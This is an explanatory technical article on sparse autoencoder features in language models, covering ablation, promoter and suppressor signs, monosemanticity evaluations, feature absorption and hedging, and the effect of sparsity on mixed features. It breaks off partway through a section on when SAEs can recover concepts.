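# Sparse autoencoder features that suppress a behaviour: mixed signs, mixed meanings and what they do to localisation claims

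## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what does removing one measure?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into simpler parts called features. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs, has relied heavily on these features since 2023. A researcher labels a feature by looking at the text that activates it, using a label such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "plural subject", and may then treat the feature as part of the mechanism behind some behaviour. The usual test is to remove the feature, and if the behaviour weakens, the feature supported it. But removal sometimes strengthens the behaviour, and the same feature can support it on some prompts and suppress it on others. These results complicate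 the claim that a behaviour resides in a short list of top-ranked features. How much they complicate it depends on what a feature is and what removing one measures.

### Activations, the residual stream and logits

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes vectors of numbers, called activations, at each token. Most sparse autoencoder (SAE) work concentrates on the activations in the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from this sum through a linear projection and adds its output back.

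Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can subtract a vector from the stream in the middle of the model and run the later layers on what remains. The stream has no natural coordinate axes, because rotating it, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

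After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so if the logit for "are" is 2.0 higher than the logit for "is", "are" is about 7.4 times as likely. The target metric, which is the number used to represent the behaviour under study, is often a logit difference, but it can also be accuracy or the probability of the right answer.

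### Superposition

A single neuron can respond to, or stand for, several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a unit is called polysemantic, while a unit that stands for only one concept is monosemantic.

A leading explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store far more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each one its own almost perpendicular direction. Because these directions overlap slightly, a concept that is present makes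 others look slightly present too, which is called interference. If each concept is sparse (absent from most inputs), two of them rarely appear together, so interference does little harm.

In one experiment by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, a network had to store five input properties in two dimensions. When the properties were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 account of deep learning theory, says that important or frequent concepts tend to get the cleaner directions, while rare or unimportant ones can be packed together with little loss. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far their toy results carry over to large language models.

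If the superposition hypothesis is roughly right, the right units are directions in activation space rather than neurons, and there are more of these directions than the space has dimensions. SAEs are an attempt to find them.

### How an SAE splits an activation vector

Let x be the activation vector at one token, for example the residual stream after layer 12. The SAE has two parts. Its encoder computes an activation for each feature i:

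$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here the vector $w_i$ and the number $b_i$ are learned, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, which is the same for every input, and $b$ is a constant offset. The reconstruction always leaves out some of $x$. This difference is the reconstruction error, $\varepsilon(x) = x - \hat{x}$, so $x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon(x)$.

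Training has to keep the error small while using few features at a time. The loss in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, has one term for each aim:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

averaged over the training data. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the balance. The length of $d_i$ appears in the penalty because training could otherwise shrink the activations and lengthen the decoder directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

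Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. The penalty shrinks all positive activations toward zero. TopK avoids this, but it makes features depend on one another, because a feature can be zero at a token simply because k others were larger. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) removes this dependence by replacing TopK, after training, with JumpReLU, which keeps an activation only if it exceeds a fixed threshold.

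The three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had between about 1 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The part that reconstructions miss affects a model's performance. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE, performance fell to the level expected of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

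Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations from few parts. Neither loss measures what the language model does next, so linking a feature to a behaviour requires a separate experiment. A feature's activation is zero or positive, so the feature can add its direction to the reconstruction but never subtract it. A feature that suppresses a behaviour therefore does so by being active.

### Removing a feature

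Ablation is that separate experiment. The researcher runs the model up to the layer where the SAE sits, takes away what feature i adds there, and lets the rest of the model run on the edited vector:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The other features and the reconstruction error stay the same. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) gets the same vector in more steps: encode x, set one activation to zero, decode, and add back the stored error. Without the last step, the measurement would also include the effect of replacing x with an imperfect copy. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) also treat the error as a separate component of the model in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open model, the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

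Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) mostly use a different baseline in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They run the model once on the full reconstruction and once on the reconstruction minus one feature, so the error is missing from both runs. This isolates the feature just as well, but the later layers start from $\hat{x}$, so the result applies to a slightly different model.

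An ablation also requires choosing which token positions to edit. Hoang and colleagues edit only the position whose output they study, whereas Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, subtract the feature at every position after the first. This also removes what later attention layers would have carried forward of the feature from earlier tokens. To ablate several features together, one subtracts the sum of their terms, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does with whole feature sets.

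Setting the activation to zero is zero ablation. Mean ablation sets it to its average $\bar{f}_i$ over some set of texts instead:

$$x' = x - (f_i(x) - \bar{f}_i)\, d_i$$

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the usual argument for mean ablation over zero ablation, which is that zero has no special meaning for an activation. This is less true of SAE features, which are normally zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation removes what varies across the chosen texts and keeps what is constant. The two methods can give different results, most visibly where a feature is inactive, because zero ablation changes nothing there while mean ablation adds a small amount of the feature's direction.

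### Contribution and its sign

Write m for the target metric. The contribution of feature i on a given input is the metric with the feature present minus the metric with it ablated:

$$C_i = m(x) - m(x')$$

A feature is a promoter if its contribution is positive, meaning that removing it weakens the behaviour, and a suppressor if its contribution is negative, meaning that removing it strengthens the behaviour. The term "suppressor" describes only the sign of the contribution, not the mechanism that produces it.

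Suppose that the metric is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and that it stands at 2.0 on some prompt.

| Feature | Metric after ablation | Contribution | Ablated minus baseline | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | Promoter |
| B | 2.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 | Suppressor |

With both features in place, "are" is 7.4 times as likely as "is". Removing feature A lowers that ratio to about 1.6, and removing feature B instead raises it to about 16. The two contributions may not add up, because the later layers are nonlinear. If they did, removing A and B together would leave the metric at 1.3 (2.0 − 1.5 + 0.8), but the real number could be quite different.

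The fourth column is included because much of the literature subtracts in the opposite order. Marks and colleagues define a feature's indirect effect as the metric with the feature set to zero minus the original metric. Hoang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues also subtract the baseline from the edited run. In all three papers, a positive number for the target behaviour indicates a suppressor, so its sign has to be flipped before it is compared with a contribution as defined here. Signs also reverse when the metric is loss, because lower loss is better. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), for instance, scores ablations by the change in loss, so a useful component has a negative value of "with minus without". The order of the two tokens matters too. If the metric is "is" minus "are" instead, A and B swap roles.

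Guo and colleagues report a suppressor feature in Gemma-2-9B, an open model by Google. The model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zero-ablating the feature raises this to 0.403, so the feature's contribution is −0.054. They picked the example after running their main analyses, so it is evidence that such features exist but little evidence of how common they are.

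Calculus gives a rough idea of where the sign comes from. For a small edit,

$$C_i \approx f_i(x)\,\bigl(d_i \cdot \nabla m(x)\bigr)$$

where the gradient ∇m(x) is the direction in which a small push on the activations would raise the metric fastest. An active feature has a positive $f_i$, so the sign depends on whether its decoder direction points with the gradient or against it. This is only an approximation, but a fairly good one for signs. In the four pairs of model and SAE that Guo and colleagues tested, the gradient predicted the sign of single-feature zero ablations correctly in 91–97% of the cases with a nonzero effect. The decoder direction never changes. The gradient does, because it depends on everything the later layers do with the rest of the prompt, and this leaves room for one feature to have both signs.

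### Three properties that are easy to confuse

People call a feature or a group of features "mixed" for at least three reasons. A feature can be polysemantic, meaning it responds to or stands for more than one thing. It can also be sign-mixed, meaning it contributes positively in some contexts and negatively in others. A group of features, such as a top-k list, is a sign-mixed set if it contains both promoters and suppressors. None of these properties implies either of the others, as some invented cases show.

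A feature can be polysemantic without changing sign. For example, a feature might be active on both academic citations and Korean text, and raise the logit of an opening bracket in both. If the metric is that logit minus the logit of a comma, the feature is a promoter wherever it is active. A list of such features would contain no suppressors.

Suppose a feature becomes active only on mentions of France, and its only effect is to raise the logit of "France". Let the metric be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the strongest wrong one. On "The city of Paris is located in the country of", the feature is a promoter. On "She flew from France to Tokyo, a city in the country of", it is a suppressor if "France" is the strongest competitor to "Japan". The feature then has opposite signs on the two prompts, although its meaning is the same. Its average contribution over both kinds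 of prompt could even be near zero, although it matters on each of them. The sign also depends on the metric, because with "France" minus "Japan" throughout, the same feature would be a promoter on both prompts. On the Paris prompt alone, it could also appear in a list that contains only promoters.

A set of features can be sign-mixed even if none of its features is polysemantic or sign-mixed. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found features that promote particular verb forms, some singular and some plural. Suppose that one feature always favours "are", another always favours "is", and the metric is again "are" minus "is". The first is then a promoter and the second a suppressor on every prompt where they are active, and each has a single clear meaning. Marks and colleagues keep features with large effects in either direction, so their selection rule would put both in the same set.

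## Do sparse autoencoder features stand for single concepts?

Researchers developed SAEs to find monosemantic units, and Bricken and colleagues gave detailed early evidence that this had largely worked. They studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons and focused on one SAE that splits their activity into 4,096 features. One member of the team scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in the texts that activate them most and show their other meanings only in texts that activate them weakly, so the team divided each unit's activation range into 11 intervals and scored 412 intervals separately. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the annotator could not even guess what it stood for. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

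Templeton and colleagues applied the approach to Claude 3 Sonnet. They had Claude 3 write an explanation for each sampled feature and then rate how relevant the explanation was to the texts that activated the feature. By this measure, features were again much more interpretable than neurons.

Bricken and colleagues, who made the original claim of monosemanticity, wrote that they did not believe their features were completely monosemantic, because some polysemanticity could be hidden in weak activations. Their scores also suggested this, since texts that activated a feature strongly fitted its explanation better than texts that activated it weakly.

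### Are the most active features the clearest?

Most evaluations average a score over features and give each feature the same weight. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that a few features account for a large share of an SAE's activity, so a good average can hide problems in the features a researcher meets most often. They define the dominance of a feature at a token as its share of the total activation there:

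$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

They average this over many tokens and sort each SAE's features into quarters by the average. In SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation at a token, and in some SAEs more than 30%.

The monosemanticity test used up to 80 features per SAE, 20 from each quarter. A language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature based on 20 texts that activate it strongly. Using only that explanation, the model then had to rank three new texts by how strongly they activate the feature: one strong, one middling and one weak. A feature's score is the fraction of these rankings that were exactly right, so random guessing would score about 17%.

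The ranking task avoids a weakness of simpler tests, in which the judge predicts only whether a feature is active. Suppose a feature responds to mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles, both rare. A random sample of texts will probably contain neither, and an explanation that covers only Socrates will then look perfect, because the judge will correctly predict "inactive" for every text.

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 features. Features in the most dominant quarter averaged 61.8%, against 64.1% for the rest. This deficit persisted when they lengthened the explanations, compared features of similar frequency, or changed the explaining and judging models. It is statistically clear (p = 6.8 × 10⁻⁸) but small, and only 65.2% of the SAEs showed it. Most of the benchmark uses small language models, with 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters, but the deficit also appeared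 in further tests on Gemma-2-9B and on Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion.

The size of the deficit depends heavily on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | Score of the most dominant quarter (%) | Difference from the rest (points) | Median number of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | −5.9 | 49 |
| TopK | 59.2 | −5.1 | 100 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | −4.0 | 50 |
| PAnneal | 67.1 | −3.2 | 292 |
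| Standard ReLU | 60.5 | −1.1 | 354 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | +1.1 | 682 |
| Gated | 60.8 | +1.7 | 1,383 |

BatchTopK, Matryoshka and PAnneal are variants that enforce sparsity in other ways. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Its name is unrelated to gating features, which control whether another pathway in the language model has its effect.

In JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, the most dominant features scored slightly higher than the rest, but neither difference was statistically significant. Zhang and Wang attribute these exceptions to training settings that left too many features active. The median Gated SAE had more features active at once than the activation vector has dimensions, and with that many active, no single feature can make up much of the total.

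They tested this explanation on 105 SAEs trained on synthetic data, where they knew the 128 underlying concepts and could control sparsity. For each feature, they measured the gap between its correlations with the best-matching and second-best-matching concepts. A small gap indicates mixing. The gap was now significantly smaller in the dominant quarter of features for all 15 JumpReLU SAEs, but for only 3 of the 15 Gated ones. The explanation therefore works well for JumpReLU but does not account for most of the Gated exception. The base model also matters. In the SAEs they trained on GPT-2 Small, dominant features scored 2.7 points higher than the others.

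Dominant features also tend to have more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang call two features redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). In the median SAE, a feature in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

A high explanation score does not prove that a feature has only one meaning, because an explanation can predict a polysemantic feature well by listing all its meanings. The instructions set a 15-word limit to discourage such lists, but the explanations averaged about 23 words. Dominance is a share of activation, not a measured effect, although Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as contributing most to the model's computation. A very active feature contributes almost nothing to a metric if its decoder direction is at right angles to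 the metric's gradient.

### Words with several meanings

Ambiguous words offer a way to test SAE features without relying on written explanations of them. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) took 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half the pairs, as with two uses of "space" for a gap, and different meanings in the rest, as with the space between someone's teeth and the space in which astronauts walk. They recorded which SAE feature was most active at the word in each sentence. Ideally, this would be the same feature in both sentences if the word's meaning is the same, and a different one if it isn't.

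Minegishi and colleagues recommend scores that also penalise an SAE for splitting identical meanings, because an SAE could separate different meanings perfectly by activating features at random. On one such score, F1, standard ReLU SAEs did best, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. JumpReLU and TopK were designed to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, so improving that trade-off did not make features better at distinguishing word meanings. Accuracy rose with dictionary size until the dictionary had about 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions, then levelled off. Most of these SAEs were trained on layer 4 activations from GPT-2 Small, using sentences from the same source as the test, so the results are hard to generalise.

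Zhang and Wang rank the designs differently, with TopK scoring higher than standard ReLU in every quarter except the most dominant. This suggests that the two tests measure different properties, both called monosemanticity. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the two studies used different models and SAEs.

Neither passing nor failing the word test shows whether a feature stands for a single concept. A feature that distinguishes "space" meaning outer space from "space" meaning a gap might also respond to something unrelated that is absent from the test sentences. A feature that responds to the written word "space" in every sense fails the test, although it has one simple description. Minegishi and colleagues also acknowledge that the most active feature may be unrelated to the word's meaning.

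In one of their own examples, they multiplied the decoder direction of the top feature by the unembedding matrix, which gives a rough idea of the tokens the feature favours. For "space" in the context of astronauts, the favoured tokens included "flight" and "gravity". For "ball" in the sense of a dance, the top two were "oons" and "istics", which complete "balloons" and "ballistics". That feature seems to respond to the word's spelling, much as some supposed reasoning features turn out to respond to surface words.

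### Can a feature be taken apart?

A feature can have one clear meaning and still be a compound of simpler ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether features are atomic, meaning that they cannot be divided into more basic features. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, using the decoder directions of the first one as its data. The meta-SAE rebuilds each direction as a sum of a few directions from its own dictionary:

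$$d_i \approx \sum_j a_{ij}\, m_j$$

(leaving out a constant offset), where $m_j$ is a direction in the new dictionary and most of the weights $a_{ij}$ are zero. For example, a feature for Einstein decomposed into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

Bricken and colleagues noticed that larger SAEs split broad features into narrower ones. A dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64 (a way of writing data as plain characters), while a dictionary of 4,096 had three, including one mainly for letters and one for digits. They suggested that an unlimited dictionary would eventually recover an idealised set of "true features".

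Leask and colleagues tested what larger dictionaries add by inserting features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, mainly using GPT-2 Small SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that made it worse overlapped with something already there. They found many of both kinds, and some overlapping features resembled several features of the smaller SAE.

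Leask and colleagues use an example to show how a feature can stand for a combination of concepts. A small SAE has three features for colours and three for shapes, so it needs two active features per object. A larger one can have nine features for the combinations, such as "blue square", and then needs only one. Training rewards using fewer active features, so a larger dictionary can contain more compounds as well as finer distinctions. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size that suits the task.

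A compound is not necessarily polysemantic. "Scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" all describe Einstein, and a feature that becomes active only on Einstein does not respond to unrelated concepts. But the parts can still pull a metric in different directions. Substituting the sum above into the approximation for a contribution gives

$$C_i \approx f_i(x) \sum_j a_{ij}\,\bigl(m_j \cdot \nabla m(x)\bigr)$$

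Suppose the metric is the logit of "physics" minus the logit of "Berlin". The "scientist" part of the feature would probably raise the metric and the "Germany" part lower it. Ablating the feature removes both parts together, so it shows only their net effect.

The decomposition describes the geometry of decoder directions. It does not establish that the language model's later layers treat the parts separately. Showing that would require intervening on each part. The parts may also be compounds themselves, because a meta-SAE is still an SAE.

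### Better than neurons, and still mixed

The case for SAEs is strongest when they are compared with ordinary neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, using texts sorted into classes such as parts of speech or news topics. For each class, they took the 80 units with the highest average activation, then measured how much the lists overlapped. With four parts of speech, about 38% of the top neurons in Gemma-2-2B appeared in all four lists, compared with about 18% of the top features in an SAE with about 16,000 features.

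Overlap is a crude measure, because a unit might be active at around 20 on sports news and around 100 on business news. Anyone who knew the activation could then tell the classes apart. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also compare the full distributions of activations. Let $p_1, \dots, p_k$ be a unit's activation distributions for k classes, M their average, and H the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The separability of the unit is

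$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. The average over all units in a layer is the concept-separability score:

| Texts sorted by | Neurons | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topic | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
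| Emotion | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia category | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entity type | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The SAE features score higher on every dataset, and the larger SAE always beats the smaller one, but part of the advantage may come from the scoring rule. A unit scores 1 whenever all its activations fall in a single class, and a rarely active feature can meet that condition by chance. The classes are also broad, so a feature that responds to boxing and to cricket scores would count as perfectly separated if both fall under sports news.

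These results are compatible with the finding that many features are not monosemantic, because "better than neurons" is a comparison with a low baseline. In the study by Bricken and colleagues, the annotator could make no sense of the median neuron. Halving the overlap between parts of speech is an improvement, but all four classes still share nearly a fifth of the top features. Zhang and Wang compare features with other features, so their result would stand even if every feature were clearer than every neuron. The separability score also weights all features equally, the practice Zhang and Wang criticise, so a layer can have a high average while its most active features are the least clear.

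### What activates a feature and what it does

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the inputs that activate a feature or the direction the feature adds. Neither is enough to determine how the output changes when a researcher removes the feature. A few of the studies also intervened on features.

Fereidouni and colleagues tried to erase one class from the model while leaving the others intact, and scored each attempt by the loss of accuracy on the target class minus the average loss on the others. One of their methods weakens an activation in proportion to the probability that it came from the target class. It worked more precisely on SAE features than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they used zero ablation on the group of units most active for the class, SAE features did better in only 19 of 40. The greater separability of SAE features helped with the first method, which accounts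 for the strength of each activation, but gave no advantage with zero ablation.

Zhang and Wang examined two features in an SAE for Pythia-160M. One activates on "the", the other on possessives such as "whose". One was active at 316 tokens, the other at 57, and both at only 7, so anyone labelling them by their inputs would consider them distinct. But their decoder directions are similar, with a cosine of 0.74, and they have nearly the same effect. When the researchers added each direction to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither feature was active, the logit of the word "aim" rose by an average of 0.56 for one and 0.61 for the other.

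Bricken and colleagues also tested whether a feature's inputs predict its effects. They gave Claude an explanation based on the feature's inputs and had it guess which tokens the feature makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance. Inputs are therefore a useful guide to effects, at least in a one-layer model, where no later layers can change what a feature adds.

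Even there, one of the clearest features changes sign, as the invented France feature did. It activates on Arabic script, and in one short passage, ablating it made the Arabic tokens less likely and the full stop more likely. If the metric is the log-probability of the actual next token, the feature is a promoter when that token is Arabic and a suppressor when it is the full stop.

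## Why does training produce features that mix concepts or oppose each other?

An SAE can reach the lowest possible loss and still learn features that mix several concepts, because the loss measures only reconstruction error and feature activity. Mixed features often give a lower loss than separate ones. The clearest evidence comes from proofs and from experiments on synthetic data, where researchers choose the concepts, give each a fixed direction, and compare those directions with the features the SAE learns. The evidence from real language models is less direct because nobody knows their true concepts.

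### Absorption

When one concept implies another, an SAE's feature for the general concept often fails to activate on examples of the specific one, as Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption*. The word "short" starts with S, so one would expect both a general feature for the initial letter and a specific feature for the word to be active on it. In a public SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, however, feature 6510 is active on most words that start with S but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. The paper calls it absorption when the specific feature's decoder direction includes the direction of the general concept and the general feature stays inactive where it should be active.

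The reason is that one active feature costs less than two. Let $g$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for "short", at right angles and both of length 1. The activation vector is $g$ on other S-words, which make up a fraction $p_g$ of tokens, and $g + s$ on "short", which makes up a fraction $p_{gs}$. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs in which the amount of absorption, δ, runs from 0 to 1:

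| Feature | Encoder vector | Decoder direction | Activation on other S-words | Activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | $g - \delta s$ | $g$ | 1 | $1 - \delta$ |
| Specific | $s$ | $s + \delta g$ | 0 | 1 |

On "short", the decoder adds up $(1-\delta)g + (s + \delta g) = g + s$, so the reconstruction is perfect whatever δ is. The average activity, which the sparsity penalty charges for, is

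$$p_g + (2 - \delta)\,p_{gs}$$

and it falls steadily as δ rises. With $p_g = 0.20$ and $p_{gs} = 0.05$, it drops from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. This version of the penalty charges for activations alone. The loss that Templeton and colleagues used also multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction, and absorption makes the specific feature's direction longer. Absorption still pays under that loss, because the cost on "short" falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41.

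The proof only compares SAEs within this family, so it doesn't establish that training leads to full absorption. In simulations with four concepts and four features, training recovered every concept when they occurred independently, and led to full absorption when one concept occurred only alongside another. Absorption was partial when the strength of the general concept varied, or when the specific concept occurred on its own 5% of the time. In both cases, the general feature still activated when the two concepts occurred together, but more weakly.

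Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in language models using the task of naming a word's first letter. They found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably misses some cases, because it counts only those where a single feature has by far the largest ablation effect. However, spelling is only one task, and in it every word implies a more general concept.

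In the "short" example, absorption moved a positive contribution from one feature to another without making any contribution negative. Chanin and colleagues measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters, and ablating feature 1085 changed this metric far more than ablating any other feature. They then used a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) to estimate the direction for "starts with S". When they removed that direction from feature 1085 before ablating it, the feature no longer had a significant effect. So feature 1085, which anyone would label "short", promoted the letter S, while the feature labelled "starts with S" contributed nothing on that word.

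### Too few features

Absorption occurs when an SAE has room for a feature for each concept. When the SAE is too narrow for that, concepts mix in a different way, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call hedging in *Feature Hedging* (2025). In their simplest experiment, they trained a single-feature SAE on data with two concepts, P and Q, whose directions are at right angles. Ideally the feature would represent P, the more frequent concept, and ignore Q. It did so when the two occurred independently. But the feature's direction included some of Q when Q was more common alongside P than elsewhere, and a negative amount of Q when Q was less common alongside P.

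A simplified calculation shows where the negative part comes from. Suppose the feature has activation 1 when P is present and 0 otherwise. On tokens without P, the SAE can only output its constant offset, and the offset that minimises squared error contains the average amount of Q on those tokens. On tokens with P, the decoder direction has to correct that average. If Q is present on a fraction $q_1$ of tokens with P and a fraction $q_0$ of tokens without it, the best decoder direction is

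$$d = P + (q_1 - q_0)\,Q$$

In the anticorrelated experiment, $q_1$ was 0.1 and $q_0$ was 0.2, which gives $P - 0.1Q$. The feature subtracts Q because the offset has already added too much of it.

A stronger sparsity penalty can remove positive mixing, because a feature that contains some of Q also activates on tokens with Q alone, which increases the penalty. It doesn't remove negative mixing, because subtracting Q never makes the feature active more often and so doesn't increase the penalty.

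To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old feature had included part of a concept that had no feature of its own, it should lose that part once the concept gets one. They therefore measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement along random directions. In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this score was much higher with 4,096 features or fewer than with more, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. When one new feature came to represent CSS style sheets, the old feature that lost the most in that direction was for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use to link to style sheets.

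These results are good evidence that features in language-model SAEs contain parts of concepts that have no feature of their own. They are weaker evidence about opposition, because the score measures the size of each movement but not its direction. It therefore counts a feature's loss of a positive component the same as the loss of a negative one.

Changing the width cannot remove both problems, because hedging is worse in narrow SAEs and absorption is worse in wide ones. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring small nested groups of features to reconstruct the input on their own, but each small group is in effect a narrow SAE, so it hedges more.

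### Too few active features

The average number of features active per token, known as L0, also matters. Researchers usually treat it as a free choice, with a lower L0 giving simpler descriptions and a higher L0 giving better reconstructions. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, roughly the number of concepts present on an average token.

They tested this with five concepts, each present 40% of the time, so that two were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, and it moved away from that solution. When one concept was correlated with the other four, the features for those four came to include some of it. The added component was positive when the correlation was +0.4 and negative when it was −0.4. With no correlation, there was no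 added component.

Training produces features that mix concepts because mixing can reduce squared error. Suppose only one feature can be active, concept A occurs alone on 40% of tokens, and A and B occur together on another 40%, all with strength 1. A feature that represents only A reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses B in the second, for an average squared error of 0.4. A feature that points halfway between A and B reconstructs the second group perfectly and has an error of 0.5 on the first, which halves the average to 0.2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove, for two concepts and one active feature, that the best SAE mixes the concepts whenever they sometimes occur together. They also prove that the correct solution isn't a local minimum when L0 is too low, so training moves away from it wherever it starts. The two-concept proof considers only positive mixtures, and the clearest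 evidence for negative components comes from the simulation.

In a larger simulation, with 50 concepts of which 11 were present on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct dictionary and the same L0. Choosing between them by reconstruction error would therefore have meant picking the wrong one. Every feature in the low-L0 SAE mixed concepts, especially the features for frequent concepts. Too high an L0 (18) also caused mixing, but left many features correct.

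Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure mixing in real models indirectly, by how similar the features' decoder directions are to one another. The directions should be more similar if many features share components of the same concepts. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and features classified labelled concepts best at about the same L0. Public SAEs often have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso infer that most are too sparse. The figure of 200 is rough, since the similarity curve for one of the Gemma layers was nearly flat over a wide range. They also found signs that a single L0 can be too high for some features and too low for others.

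This may help explain the deficit that Zhang and Wang found in the most dominant features. The deficit was largest in SAE types with few active features (a low L0), and a low L0 damages features for frequent concepts the most. The models and SAEs differ, though, so the match is only suggestive.

### When can an SAE recover the concepts?

The simulations so far mostly use concepts at right angles, so all the mixing comes from how often concepts occur together. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead study concepts that occur independently but have to share dimensions. They assume that the activation vector is a linear mixture of concept strengths, that each concept is absent with the same probability S, and that overlapping concepts are arranged as opposite pairs or polygons, as in the toy models by Elhage and colleagues. Their SAE has at least as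 many features as concepts, uses the same weights in encoder and decoder, and has no offsets or sparsity penalty.

Under these assumptions, they prove that an SAE with one feature per concept, pointing in exactly the right direction, minimises the reconstruction error. The activations can still be wrong. In one of their examples, three concepts have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension, where they partly cancel and leave 0.2. The three features then have activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest concept looks weaker than the weakest one, and the concept with strength 0.8 seems absent.

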